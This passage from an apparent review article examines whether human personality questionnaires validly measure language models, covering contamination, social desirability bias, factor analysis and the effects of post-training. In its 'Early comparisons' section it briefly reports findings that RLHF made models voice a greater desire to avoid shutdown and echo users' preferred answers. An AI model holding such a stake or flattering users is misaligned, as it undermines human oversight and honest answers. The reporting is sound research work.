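- **Hit a target.** The model had to choose the answer that would produce a low, middle or high score. Here too, the baseline is a random choice.

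| Task | Baseline | Average of 21 models | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall an item (similarity) | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Fill in a keyword (correct answers) | 16% to 41%, depending on the questionnaire | 39% | 79% |
| Name the trait (accuracy measure from 0 to 1) | 0.20 for the BFI | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Score the options (average error in points) | 1.60 on a five-point scale | 0.44 | 0.01 |
| Hit a target (average error in points) | 1.73 on a five-point scale | 0.45 | 0.10 |

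Han and colleagues conclude that popular inventories are strongly contaminated, but the evidence that models memorized exact items varies by model. The average model's attempt to recall an item was no closer to the original than a general description of the trait. GPT-5 did much better, particularly on the BFI, where its similarity score was 0.67 and it filled in 84% of the keywords correctly. The recall task may underestimate memorization, because a model could have memorized every item but not its number, and the keyword task may overestimate it, because a model can sometimes predict a word from the rest of the sentence.

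Models were almost perfect at naming the trait each item measures, but they could do this without having memorized the test. Anyone who understands English can see that "has a forgiving nature" is about agreeableness. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* supports this explanation with a much simpler program that only compares the meaning of each item with short definitions of traits and values. The program matched 77% to 81% of the items on established questionnaires to the right trait or value. Random guessing is therefore too low a baseline for detecting memorization. A fairer baseline would be how well models classify new, unpublished items.

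The target task shows that many models can produce a chosen score when a researcher tells them to, but not that they do so without being told. Han and colleagues leave the effect of contamination on actual test results to future research. A model only needs to know what an item measures to show social desirability bias. Even if it has never seen the BFI, it can recognize that "worries a lot" describes something undesirable.

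### What rewriting the items can do

The most common remedy for memorization is to reword the items. Bhandari and colleagues did this, using a similarity score to check that the meaning stayed close to the original. Their models still had a mostly desirable profile, which suggests that models can produce one without relying on memorized sentences. But the researchers didn't report results for the original items, so they can't show whether rewording changed anything. Salecha and colleagues compared original and paraphrased items and found about as much social desirability bias with both. This is good evidence that the bias doesn't depend on exact wording, at least in the models they tested.

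A paraphrase usually leaves the trait just as obvious. To try to hide it, *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* replaced the trait words in all 84 items of the BFI and a values questionnaire with descriptions of behavior. For example, "is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". On the original BFI, the trait that an item measures explained 49% of the variation in a model's answers. On the rewritten version, it explained 24%, compared with about 9% if items were assigned to traits at random. The share fell in all eight models. On the values questionnaire, it fell only from 53% to 43%, which could be due to chance.

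Part of a model's apparent consistency on the BFI therefore seems to depend on how obvious the items are. But the new items may measure the traits less well. For example, someone who keeps talking after everyone else has run out of things to say may be inconsiderate as well as extraverted. Giving both versions to people would show how much the rewriting itself lowers consistency when the respondents do have the trait. The models could still recognize many of the rewritten items, so the experiment reduced the cues without removing them.

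### Choosing between equally flattering statements

Another remedy is to make respondents choose between two statements that sound equally good. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) builds a Big Five test from 30 such pairs. Each pair combines statements about two different traits. The model rates on a seven-point scale which statement describes it better, so it can't give a flattering answer by endorsing both.

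The scoring has to allow for this format. If researchers only counted how often a respondent preferred each trait, a high score on one trait would force a low score on another, and everyone would have the same total. Okada and colleagues instead used a statistical model that estimates how strongly a respondent would endorse each statement and treats the answer as the difference between those two strengths.

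Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic played 50 characters with known Big Five profiles. Each character took the matched-pairs test once with instructions to be honest and once with instructions to make a really good impression. The models also rated the same 60 statements one at a time. With these single ratings, the instruction to look good significantly shifted scores in the desirable direction for all 45 combinations of model and trait. With matched pairs, only 4 of the 45 changes were significant.

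However, matched pairs usually described the characters less accurately. Correlations between the estimated and assigned profiles mostly stayed above .50, but they were often higher with ordinary ratings. Some of this loss may come from matched pairs giving only 30 answers instead of 60. Okada and colleagues recommend ordinary ratings for recovering an assigned character under honest conditions, and matched pairs when conditions might encourage flattering answers.

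This is strong evidence that matched pairs make deliberate faking harder, but weaker evidence about how models usually answer, because the researchers told the models to fake and gave them characters to play. Two of the nine models tested, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also supplied the ratings used to match the statements. Okada and colleagues checked these ratings against human judgments, but what counts as desirable can still differ between cultures.

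### Correcting for one-sided answers

Directional bias is easier to correct than social desirability bias. Researchers can use equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, or report the two estimates from the equation separately. Meyer and colleagues found in their experiments that reversing the response scale for every item doesn't help. They suggest reversing it for only half the items, so that a preference for one end of the scale would raise some scores and lower others. This would be simpler than writing new items, but nobody has tested whether it works.

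Researchers can also look for differences between models that remain after removing general habits. *Machine individuality* (2026) does this with ratings of words on 14 scales, including how moral or emotionally positive a word is. It separates what the models have in common, each model's tendency to give high or low ratings, and each model's unusual reactions to particular words. These unusual reactions accounted for 4.8% to 34.0% of the variation, depending on the scale, and formed coherent patterns across scales. Models can therefore differ in how they respond to content, as well as in how high or low they tend to rate. But a model that rates certain words unusually does not necessarily have an unusual personality, and word ratings are only indirect evidence of what a model does in a task.

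## Whether the answers have the structure of human personality

A person's extraversion score is an average over items about parties, conversation and taking the lead. The average is meaningful because people who agree with one of these items tend to agree with the others, while their answers are much less related to how tidy or anxious they are. A model's answers may not follow this pattern, in which case their average won't describe extraversion. Psychologists check for the pattern with Cronbach's alpha, factor analysis and tests of measurement invariance.

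### Cronbach's alpha

Cronbach's alpha compares how much respondents differ in their total scores with how much they differ on the single items. For a scale of *k* items, the formula is:

α = *k* / (*k* − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

Suppose a scale has four items, each with a variance of 1. If the items are unrelated, the total has a variance of 4, and alpha is 4/3 × (1 − 4/4) = 0. If every pair of items correlates at .5, the variance of the total rises to 10, and alpha is 4/3 × (1 − 4/10) = .80. Alpha becomes negative when items that should rise together tend to move in opposite directions.

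A model's score can't mean what a person's score means if alpha is low, but a high alpha isn't enough. A 12-item extraversion scale could have six items about talking and six about energy, with correlations of .8 within each half and .2 between halves. Its alpha would be .91, although it would measure two largely separate things. Alpha also tends to rise with the number of items, and Meyer and colleagues found that one-sided answers can inflate it.

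### Factor analysis

Factor analysis can detect the two halves that alpha misses. It works in four steps:

1. Researchers collect answers from many respondents and compute the correlation between every pair of items.
2. They look for a small number of unobserved variables, called factors, that would produce these correlations. Each item gets a loading on each factor, which shows how strongly the two are related. If two items load .8 and .7 on one factor and zero on all others, they should correlate at .8 × .7 = .56.
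3. They rotate the solution, which means describing the same factors in a way that gives each item a high loading on as few of them as possible.
4. They read the items that load on each factor and give it a name.

When people answer a good Big Five inventory, the items fall into five separate groups. The extraversion items, for example, load on one factor and hardly at all on the other four, and the reverse-keyed items load with the opposite sign until they are reverse-scored.

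This procedure is exploratory, because the data determine which items belong together. In a confirmatory analysis, researchers choose the groupings in advance, set all other loadings to zero and measure how well this structure fits the data. One common measure of fit is the comparative fit index (CFI), which should be at least .95. People's answers often fall below this threshold, so a language model's fit is most informative when compared with the fit for human answers.

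If a model's scores mean the same thing as people's scores, its answers should produce the same factors as people's answers, with the same items on each factor. Even if they do, factor analysis can't show what causes a factor.

### Measurement invariance

Measurement invariance is a stricter condition. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) quotes William Meredith's formal definition from 1993:

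*F*(*X* | *ξ*, *g*) = *F*(*X* | *ξ*)

Here *X* stands for the answers, *ξ* (xi) for the level of the trait, *g* for the group and *F* for the probability distribution of the answers. In other words, once we know how conscientious a respondent is, knowing whether it is a person or a model shouldn't help us predict its answers. If a moderately conscientious person rates an item 3 and an equally conscientious model rates it 4, the model's score is too high.

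Psychologists test this in steps. They first check whether both groups have the same factors, then whether the loadings are equal, and then whether the intercepts are equal, meaning that respondents at the same trait level give the same average answer. With equal loadings, researchers can compare how a trait relates to other things in the two groups. To say that a model is more conscientious than most people, they also need equal intercepts. If a model's answers don't fit the human factors, the later steps are pointless.

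### Who counts as a respondent

All these methods depend on differences between respondents. One person who fills in one questionnaire has no alpha and no factors, and neither does one model. Researchers have found three ways to get many respondents:

| Respondent | Where the differences come from | What a human-like structure would show |
|---|---|---|
| A simulated character | Descriptions in the prompt | The model portrays different people coherently |
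| A repeated run of one model | Chance in generating the text | A model's random variation resembles the differences between people |
| A whole model | Training, size and developer | Models differ from one another in human traits |

The choice of sample determines what researchers can conclude. A psychologist who has validated a test on a thousand people can use it on another person. Similarly, researchers who have validated a test on a thousand characters played by GPT-4o can use it on another character GPT-4o plays. But to claim that GPT-4o is more agreeable than Gemini, they need evidence from a sample of models.

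### Simulated characters

Serapio-García and colleagues make the best case that models' scores can meet the standards applied to human scores. They tested 18 models, and the peer-reviewed version of their study, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in December 2025. *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025), from Cambridge Judge Business School, calls their framework the first of its kind to be "scientifically validated".

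Each model simulated 1,250 respondents, using character descriptions that mention jobs, hobbies and family but don't name traits. The researchers gave every respondent all the questionnaires, so each had two extraversion scores, one from the IPIP-NEO and one from the BFI. They could correlate the two sets of scores, as psychologists do when the same people take two tests.

Serapio-García and colleagues set these standards:

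- Alpha and two related coefficients had to reach .70 on each scale.
- Scores for the same trait on the two inventories had to correlate at .60 or more on average.
- These correlations had to exceed those between different traits by at least .40 on average.
- The scores had to relate to 11 other scales roughly as people's do. For example, agreeable characters should be less aggressive.

All six base models failed. Their correlations for the same trait averaged between −.01 and .05. The other 12 models had gone through post-training, and their results were much better:

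| Model | Same trait | Different traits | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 540B | .90 | .39 | .51 |
| GPT-4o | .90 | .42 | .48 |
| Flan-PaLMChilla 62B | .87 | .39 | .48 |
| GPT-4o mini | .81 | .38 | .43 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | .80 | .39 | .42 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | .87 | .46 | .41 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | .80 | .40 | .40 |
| Llama 2-Chat 13B | .82 | .54 | .29 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | .84 | .55 | .28 |
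| Flan-PaLM 8B | .69 | .46 | .23 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | .59 | .44 | .15 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | .28 | .20 | .09 |

The first seven models in the table passed, though two of the passes are doubtful because elsewhere in the preprint the difference is .38 for GPT-4o mini and .39 for Llama 2-Chat 70B, just below the standard. Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o did best, with an alpha of at least .95 for every trait on the IPIP-NEO.

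PaLM 62B, a base model, shows why the researchers needed several coefficients. For conscientiousness, it had an alpha of −.55 but a perfect 1.00 on omega, a coefficient meant to show whether the items share a single factor.

As a rough human comparison, the Berkeley students' correlations were .75 for the same trait and .19 for different traits. GPT-4o's characters were more consistent across tests than the students, but their different traits were about twice as strongly correlated. Characters who were high on one desirable trait were probably also high on others more often than real people are.

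In the better models, the correlations with other scales also resembled those found in people. When Flan-PaLM 540B played characters, the more conscientious ones placed more value on achievement (a correlation of .74), conformity (.73) and security (.59). Another questionnaire measured what the characters valued, so these correlations show only that the model answers related questions coherently. Serapio-García and colleagues recognize this limit, and they also examined social media posts that models wrote after being assigned a personality.

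The sample of 1,250 is smaller than it looks, because it came from only 50 character descriptions, each used 25 times. Serapio-García and colleagues say the resulting variation is not the random variation between individuals that factor analysis requires. They also argue that factor analysis was unnecessary because they scored each trait as an average and the averages had passed the other checks. That argument is not fully convincing, because the averages of two inventories can agree even when many items don't belong to their intended traits.

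In their own exploratory factor analysis, over 72% of the items loaded on the expected factor for Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o. For Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, the figure was below 45%, even though the model had passed the correlation checks.

Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, gave the BFI-2 to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2-Chat 70B, each playing 100 characters, and concluded that the test's validity for people did not extend to models. No model's answers grouped the items into the five blocks found in people's answers. Only GPT-4's answers gave forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items opposite loadings, and only to a limited extent.

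They then ran confirmatory analyses. These are the results when the models could see their earlier answers:

| Respondents | Alpha | CFI, one factor per trait | CFI, three facets per trait | CFI, all five traits together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | .94 | .49 | .61 | .32 |
| GPT-3.5 | .72 | .74 | .39 | .36 |
| GPT-4 | .92 | .78 | .55 | .58 |
| People | .87 | .79 | .90 | .71 |

Llama 2's answers had a higher alpha than people's but by far the worst fit to a model with one factor per trait. GPT-4's answers fit that model as well as people's did, but not when the researchers divided each trait into facets, such as sociability, assertiveness and energy level for extraversion. GPT-4 may have portrayed its characters as generally outgoing or reserved, without the finer distinctions found in people.

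Sühr and colleagues conclude that the BFI-2 is not measurement invariant between people and these models. They could not test invariance directly because the models' answers didn't fit the human factors well enough. It is also uncertain how poor the fit is. A hundred respondents are few for a 60-item questionnaire, and small samples can make even a correct set of factors fit badly. The human figure for all five traits also comes from a different inventory.

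The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both found poor results for GPT-3.5, and neither team disputes that alpha can be high. Beyond a high alpha, Serapio-García and colleagues accept coherent total scores, while Sühr and colleagues also require the right pattern among the items. The studies also differed in the models and questionnaires they used. Sühr and colleagues suggest that PaLM may be better at simulating a range of personalities, or that the 300-item test may work better.

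Newer results are also mixed. *The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026) compares the correlations between traits in simulated characters with those in people. The pattern for DeepSeek-V3.2 correlated with the human one at .43, and that for Llama-3.1-8B at only .06. The human baseline was .56, so DeepSeek-V3.2 came fairly close to the level expected from people.

A model can produce such a pattern without having traits, because it has learned from text which traits usually go together. In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026), researchers used contrasting examples of behavior to build a separate representation of each trait with the model Qwen 2.5-7B. The relations between these representations matched a structure derived from millions of human ratings. The paper concludes that the structure is present in language itself.

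Word meanings alone could produce some factors. *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations* (2025) uses simulated people to repeat an adjective study from the development of HEXACO. One of its five factors combines "deceptive", "manipulative", "sly" and "sneaky", with loadings of .86 to .88. These words are near-synonyms, so any model that uses them correctly should rate them alike for a given character. The other four factors are introversion, assertiveness, unconventionality and a provincial, unscholarly outlook. They are easy to interpret, but they aren't the Big Five, and none resembles neuroticism.

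Evidence from models playing characters therefore bears mainly on simulation. If a model portrays people coherently, researchers have some reason to use it for fictional characters or simulated survey respondents, but they still don't know what its score means when it answers without a character. Sühr and colleagues also tested the models without characters, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered most items the same way every time, even at a temperature of 1. To create some variation, the researchers set the answer to the first item and let the models answer the other 59. The five blocks of items found in human answers did not appear in these answers either.

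### Repeated runs

In *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, the source of the HEXACO averages given earlier, Sanne Peereboom, Inga Schwabe and Bennett Kleinberg ran three GPT models about 400 times each and treated every run as a respondent. They didn't assign the models characters, but relied on chance to vary the answers, at temperatures from 0 to 1. They compared the runs with 365 people from the UK on the 60-item HEXACO inventory and a 42-item scale of dark traits.

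Most of the analyses broke down:

- GPT-4 Turbo answered some items identically in every run, so the researchers could not analyze its factors at all.
- On the dark traits, the answers of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had too little shared variation to justify looking for factors.
- On HEXACO, the confirmatory analysis gave correlations above 1 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is impossible, and no solution for GPT-4.

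People's answers fit the six HEXACO factors only moderately, with a CFI of .75, but an exploratory analysis grouped the items mostly sensibly. For both GPT models, the largest factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items. These items have little in common except the direction of their scoring, so the factor probably reflects a habit of answering. GPT-4 also had two small, sensible factors, one with honesty-humility items and one with emotionality items.

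Peereboom and colleagues also show that total scores can mislead. People who scored higher on honesty-humility tended to score lower on all four dark traits, with correlations from −.33 to −.57. GPT-4's correlations were weaker but also negative, from −.22 to −.24. A researcher who looked only at these totals might have concluded that the questionnaires worked for GPT-4, even though the factors in its answers were mostly arbitrary. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the correlations were about +.4 for all four traits, so runs that scored higher on honesty-humility also tended to score higher on traits such as sadism.

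Peereboom and colleagues suggest that the models may not have these traits at all, but their design can't settle that, because differences between runs of one model are not like differences between people. Fast typists usually make fewer mistakes than slow ones, but any one typist makes more mistakes when typing faster. Similarly, a trait could distinguish one model from another without showing up in the random variation of either. The researchers acknowledge that they had to treat each model as a population, and that nobody can validate a test on a single individual.

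The study shows that, at least for these GPT models, several hundred runs cannot substitute for several hundred people. Repeated runs are still useful for estimating how precisely a researcher knows one model's average under one prompt.

### Whole models

Surveys that rank chatbots by personality need evidence from samples of models. These samples are hard to assemble because each model counts as only one respondent, even if it took a company months to train. One-sided answers are also a problem because they make responses to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items rise and fall together across models. Meyer and colleagues report that this pattern was weaker among the ten proprietary models, but still outside the range typical of people.

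The largest sample comes from Zierahn and colleagues, who tested 244 models from 49 families in July 2026. They first assessed whether the items in five Big Five inventories suited language models. The original items did not, but items adapted for models could, so the researchers used the inventory that did best in this assessment. This makes it harder to attribute poor results to items that don't apply to language models, such as questions about parties and chores.

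Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variation in scores, so knowing which model produced a score hardly helped to predict it. Shao and colleagues found that classifiers could usually identify a model from its answers. Both results can hold because a classifier can use the exact pattern of answers to many items, including a preference for certain numbers, while a trait score averages most of that pattern away. The 3% also depends on how much variation comes from other sources, so it isn't a fixed property of language models.

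Four of the five traits also merged into one, with correlations of at least .92. At .92, two scores share about 85% of their variation, so a model's score on one of these traits nearly determines its scores on the other three. A single tendency to give desirable answers could produce this result. Zierahn and colleagues also found that instruction-tuned models scored higher on desirable traits than their base versions. If a sample mixes both kinds of model, that difference alone makes the traits rise and fall together. Testing only instruction-tuned models would show whether the traits still merge without it.

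These results cast more doubt on rankings of chatbots than on the profile that chatbots share. If nearly all chatbots describe themselves as agreeable, that remains a fact about their answers, even when the differences between them are tiny. But Zierahn and colleagues conclude that Big Five scores do not measure the same thing in models as in people, so a chatbot's score of 4.5 is not comparable to a person's.

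A single model's self-description can still look coherent. *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' ratings of themselves on many traits with how those traits go together in fictional characters, as rated by people. The match was .87 for GPT-5 and .76 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but below .50 for all the open models. Llama 4, at .08, described itself as kind and respectful but also as traitorous and incompetent. A high match may only mean that a model accepts flattering words and rejects unflattering ones, since good qualities tend to go together in fictional characters. That would fit the merging of traits that Zierahn and colleagues found.

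Models may also differ in ways that human inventories miss. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports five factors in models' descriptions of themselves, including verbosity and guardedness. The same factors appeared when the researchers averaged each model's answers across runs, so random variation between runs can't explain them. None of the five correlated reliably with a Big Five trait, although with 25 models only strong correlations would stand out.

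## How post-training changes the scores

Chatbots tend to describe themselves as organized, cooperative and calm, and Shao and colleagues suggested that training for helpfulness and safety causes this. Testing the idea requires comparing the same model before and after that training. Developers of many open models publish both the base model, which has only learned to predict text, and the assistant they made from it.

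### What post-training does

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect example conversations where an assistant answers well and train the model to give similar answers. Preference training comes next. People or another model compare two answers to the same request, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model learns to predict these preferences and scores the first model's answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model directly on the pairs of answers, without a second model to score them.

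Either step can change a questionnaire score without mentioning personality. The example conversations usually show a polite, patient assistant, and a model that learns to write this way may also describe itself this way. People who compare answers probably prefer friendly ones to irritable ones. Even training on an unrelated subject can change scores. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), training models on bad answers to trivia questions changed their scores on a moral questionnaire, most of all on care for others. *Experiences Build Characters* (2026) reports that trait scores shifted after further training on specialist texts.

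### Early comparisons

In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues had language models write large numbers of test questions, including some about personality, and gave them to models trained with different amounts of RLHF. More RLHF made the models express stronger political views and a greater desire to avoid being shut down. Larger models also repeated a user's preferred answer more often.

*Evaluating Psychological Safety of Large Language Models* reports Short Dark Triad scores for GPT-3 and InstructGPT, an early version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. InstructGPT scored higher than GPT-3 on Machiavellianism (3.54 against 3.13) and narcissism (3.49 against 3.02), but lower on psychopathy (2.51 against 2.93). On most of the test's items, agreeing raises the score, so a stronger tendency to agree could explain the two increases. It can't explain the decrease, which may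 come from training against callous answers.

*RealBehavior* (2023) compares two later OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, with 320,128 people. On the Big Five, text-davinci-002 scored below the human averages and the newer text-davinci-003 scored above them. *RealBehavior* attributes the increase to RLHF, but two commercial releases can differ in many other ways.

### Six models before and after

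Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) made a more controlled comparison in *The Personality Illusion*. They tested six open base models and the post-trained version of each. The models came from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families and had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Each model took the BFI and a questionnaire on self-regulation, which is the ability to control impulses and pursue goals. It answered every item 27 times, three times for each combination of three system prompts and three temperatures.

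The researchers then asked how well the trait scores predicted whether a model had gone through post-training. Three traits did so significantly:

| Trait | Coefficient | Effect of a score one standard deviation higher |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 1.48 | Multiplies the odds of a post-trained model by 4.4 |
| Agreeableness | 0.74 | Multiplies the odds by 2.1 |
| Neuroticism | −1.20 | Multiplies the odds by 0.3 |

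Post-trained models were more open, more agreeable and less neurotic. Han and colleagues read the coefficients as differences of about 1.5, 0.5 and 1 standard deviations between the two groups. But the coefficients come from a logistic regression, so they describe changes in odds rather than the distance between two averages.

Extraversion and conscientiousness had no significant effect. Conscientiousness may still have changed, because each coefficient measures one trait's effect with the others held constant. If post-training raises several desirable traits together, openness may already account for most of what conscientiousness could predict.

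Answers also varied less after post-training, on every trait except agreeableness. The paper's text gives a decrease of 40% for the Big Five and 45% for self-regulation, but a figure caption gives 60% to 66%. Han and colleagues conclude that post-training stabilizes the expression of traits.

Post-training may change questionnaire scores simply by concentrating a model's choices on fewer answers. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) describes an experiment in which 15 pairs of base and post-trained models chose among 30 numbers. The choices became more concentrated after post-training in all 15 pairs. One small Gemma model gave the number 17 a probability of about 3% before post-training and 99.96% after. Choosing a particular number is not a personality trait, but the same narrowing could make a model's ratings on a questionnaire more uniform.

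The third change concerned the links between traits. Han and colleagues used the Big Five to predict self-regulation scores, separately for base and post-trained models:

| Trait | Coefficient, base models | Coefficient, post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Not significant | 15.2 |
| Conscientiousness | 7.6 | 12.3 |
| Extraversion | Not significant | 23.3 |
| Agreeableness | 6.6 | 11.4 |
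| Neuroticism | Not significant | −16.3 |

They consider the post-trained pattern more coherent and closer to the human one. However, the strongest link is with extraversion, and studies of people disagree about whether that link exists. A general tendency to choose desirable answers would strengthen all five links, including that one. It would also fit Zierahn and colleagues' finding that post-trained models score higher on desirable traits than their base versions.

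### Which stage matters

*Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (2024) separates the two stages of post-training. It introduces TRAIT, a test with 8,000 multiple-choice questions about what to do in specific situations. Two of the four options fit someone high on the trait and two fit someone low on it. Scores run from 0 to 100, and choosing at random gives 50. The researchers tested Llama 2 7B, a version of it after supervised fine-tuning, and a third version after DPO:

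| Trait | Change after fine-tuning | Further change after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | −8.2 | −0.1 |
| Conscientiousness | +10.4 | −0.8 |
| Extraversion | −22.9 | +1.6 |
| Agreeableness | +22.9 | +0.6 |
| Neuroticism | −16.5 | +2.7 |
| Machiavellianism | −35.4 | +0.6 |
| Narcissism | −37.7 | +0.2 |
| Psychopathy | −49.8 | −1.4 |

Nearly all the change came from fine-tuning. To find out why, the researchers trained a classifier to label the training data as high or low on each trait. For seven of the eight traits, the imbalance between high and low examples in the fine-tuning data matched the direction of the change in score. The preference data was almost perfectly balanced.

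The composition of the data may explain the direction of the changes, but not their size. The imbalance was by far the largest for openness, which changed least, and smallest for Machiavellianism, which fell by 35 points.

This result comes from one model and one set of preference data, but preference training can affect personality scores. If the preferred answers differ from the rejected ones in personality, DPO can train a model towards a chosen profile. *More Than Just Style* (2026) uses it to make models favor either thinking or feeling. With ordinary data, the later stages may still have little effect. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) found that neither DPO nor the reinforcement learning that followed had a systematic effect on how Olmo 3 models choose between risky options.

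After post-training, openness scores fell on TRAIT but rose on the BFI. The results came from different models and different questions. A model can describe itself as curious and imaginative on the BFI and still recommend the cautious option in a specific situation on TRAIT.

### A change of trait or a new ability

All these comparisons are hard to interpret because a base model continues text and has not learned to answer questions as a particular respondent. After a questionnaire item, it may write another item or a number that often follows such text on the web. Post-training teaches it to answer, so a change in its score may mean only that it has become better at taking the test.

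A simple calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a model responds to the content of an item in a proportion *c* of cases, and otherwise picks a number at random. Let *m* be the midpoint of the scale and *θ* the score the model would get if it always responded to the content. Its average score is then:

average score = *m* + *c*(*θ* − *m*)

If *θ* is 4.5 on a five-point scale and *c* is 0.3, the model scores 3 + 0.3 × 1.5 = 3.45. If post-training raises *c* to 0.9, the score becomes 4.35, although *θ* has not changed. Fewer random answers would also reduce the variation between runs and strengthen the correlations between traits. A rise in *c* could therefore produce all three main results in *The Personality Illusion*. The researchers also gave base models a different prompt, ending in "My rating is", so the wording changed along with the training.

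Fine-tuning improves other abilities at the same stage. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports how often successive versions of OLMo 2 7B failed to recall information from their prompt. Failures fell from 194 to 58 out of 400 after supervised fine-tuning, then only to 49 and 48 in the later stages. The TRAIT scores show a similar pattern.

Part of the change on TRAIT may come from a better grasp of the test. The three dark traits fell by 41 points on average, which the paper describes as a drop of 81%, so the base model must have started near 50, the score random choices would give. But a better grasp of the test can only move a score away from the midpoint, and openness moved towards it, averaging 67.8 for base models and 56.3 for post-trained ones across all the models in the study. The two groups are not matched pairs, but the result is hard to explain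 by test-taking ability alone. The base models also averaged 81.7 on conscientiousness, so they weren't choosing at random on every trait.

### Separating the two

One solution is to give both versions the same test. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* does this for four pairs of models, using an identical prompt and reading the probabilities of the numbered answers, so that the base model doesn't have to write a reply. Agreeableness still rose after post-training in all four pairs, by 0.24 to 0.90 points. Two related values, benevolence and concern for everyone's welfare, rose in seven of eight comparisons. The difference in format therefore can't fully explain the changes in scores.

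The same researchers tested whether post-training makes models respond more strongly to obvious cues. On a questionnaire about values, the value an item measures explained 42% of the variation in answers before post-training and 61% after. On the rewritten, less obvious items, it explained 45% both before and after. This suggests that the models became better at recognizing what an item measures, or more inclined to act on it. The result is uncertain because the test included only four pairs of models, and the BFI showed no consistent pattern.

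In replies to realistic requests, the probability of expressing agreeableness or one of the two values rose in seven cases and fell in five, with an average change of zero. Post-training did change which replies the models favored, and the changes were similar across the four pairs, but they didn't match the changes on the questionnaire.

Giving a base model and its post-trained version the same prompt can put the post-trained one at a disadvantage, because developers train it to use a chat format. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), which studies a different task, tests both kinds of model with the same prompt and then tests the post-trained ones again in their own format. A difference that appears in both tests is less likely to come from the format.

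Other designs could help in different ways:

- **Control questions.** Researchers could describe a person who goes to a party every night and ask the model to rate how outgoing that person is. A base model that answers correctly can use the scale, so a later change in its self-ratings is more likely to reflect something else.
- **Text completion.** *MindShift* (2025) turns questionnaire statements into texts for the model to continue, which suits base and post-trained models alike.
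- **Models at the same stage.** *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compares base models that learned from different texts, scoring TRAIT by the most probable answer letter. None of them has gone through post-training, so differences between them can't come from it.
- **Internal activity.** *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracts patterns that represent traits from a base model at different points in its training and adds them to a post-trained version. For one trait, patterns from about three trillion tokens onwards changed the later model's behavior significantly. The base model had therefore already learned a usable representation of the trait, whether or not it could fill in a questionnaire.

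*MTI* (2026) measures four aspects of temperament from a model's behavior on tasks instead of its answers to a questionnaire. Three of them differed by 0.40 to 0.50 between the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1, while sociability hardly differed. These differences may arise partly because the base model is worse at following instructions, which can affect scores on tasks as well as questionnaires.

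### Training a character on purpose

Some developers deliberately train for personality, as Anthropic does with its constitution for Claude. *Open Character Training* (2025) is a public version of this kind of training, with 11 characters and three small open models. The researchers write a constitution for each character and use it to generate pairs of better and worse answers for DPO. Finally, they fine-tune the model on generated texts in which it reflects on itself.

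The training starts from a model that has already gone through ordinary post-training, so a questionnaire given before and after would compare two models that can both take the test. This avoids much of the problem with base models. But in the last step the model practices describing itself, and a model that has practiced describing itself as patient will probably rate itself as patient even if its other answers have not changed. Testing the model after each step would show how much of the shift in self-report comes from this practice.

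### From one version to the next

Companies also keep changing models after release. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) cites an experiment in which GPT-3.5 Turbo took the BFI every two weeks for about four months. Its scores remained stable, even though OpenAI replaced the model with a new version during that time. The paper still warns that evidence of reliability applies only to the version tested, since scores that stay stable through one update may change with the next.

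Larger updates seem to affect scores more. *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (2026) measures undesirable tendencies, such as giving in to a user who claims authority. Across four generation changes, such as from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, the newer model scored lower in 26 of 30 comparisons. Scores showed no clear direction of change after smaller updates. The 30 comparisons come from only four pairs of models, so they are not independent.

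Companies also differ in how much their models' traits change between versions. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compares versions on 40 traits and takes the largest difference between any two versions on each trait. On the paper's measure of trait strength, these differences averaged 0.26 for three versions of ChatGPT and 0.13 for both Gemini and Claude. Comparisons over longer periods are harder. *The Narcissus Hypothesis* (2025) lists published Big Five scores by release date, but they come from different tests and setups, which can change scores by themselves.

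A model can change while its name stays the same. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that one bias in a model's moral judgments halved over seven weeks, although the researchers requested the same fixed version throughout. Another bias was unchanged to three decimal places, so random variation is an unlikely explanation. The researchers found no announcement of a change.

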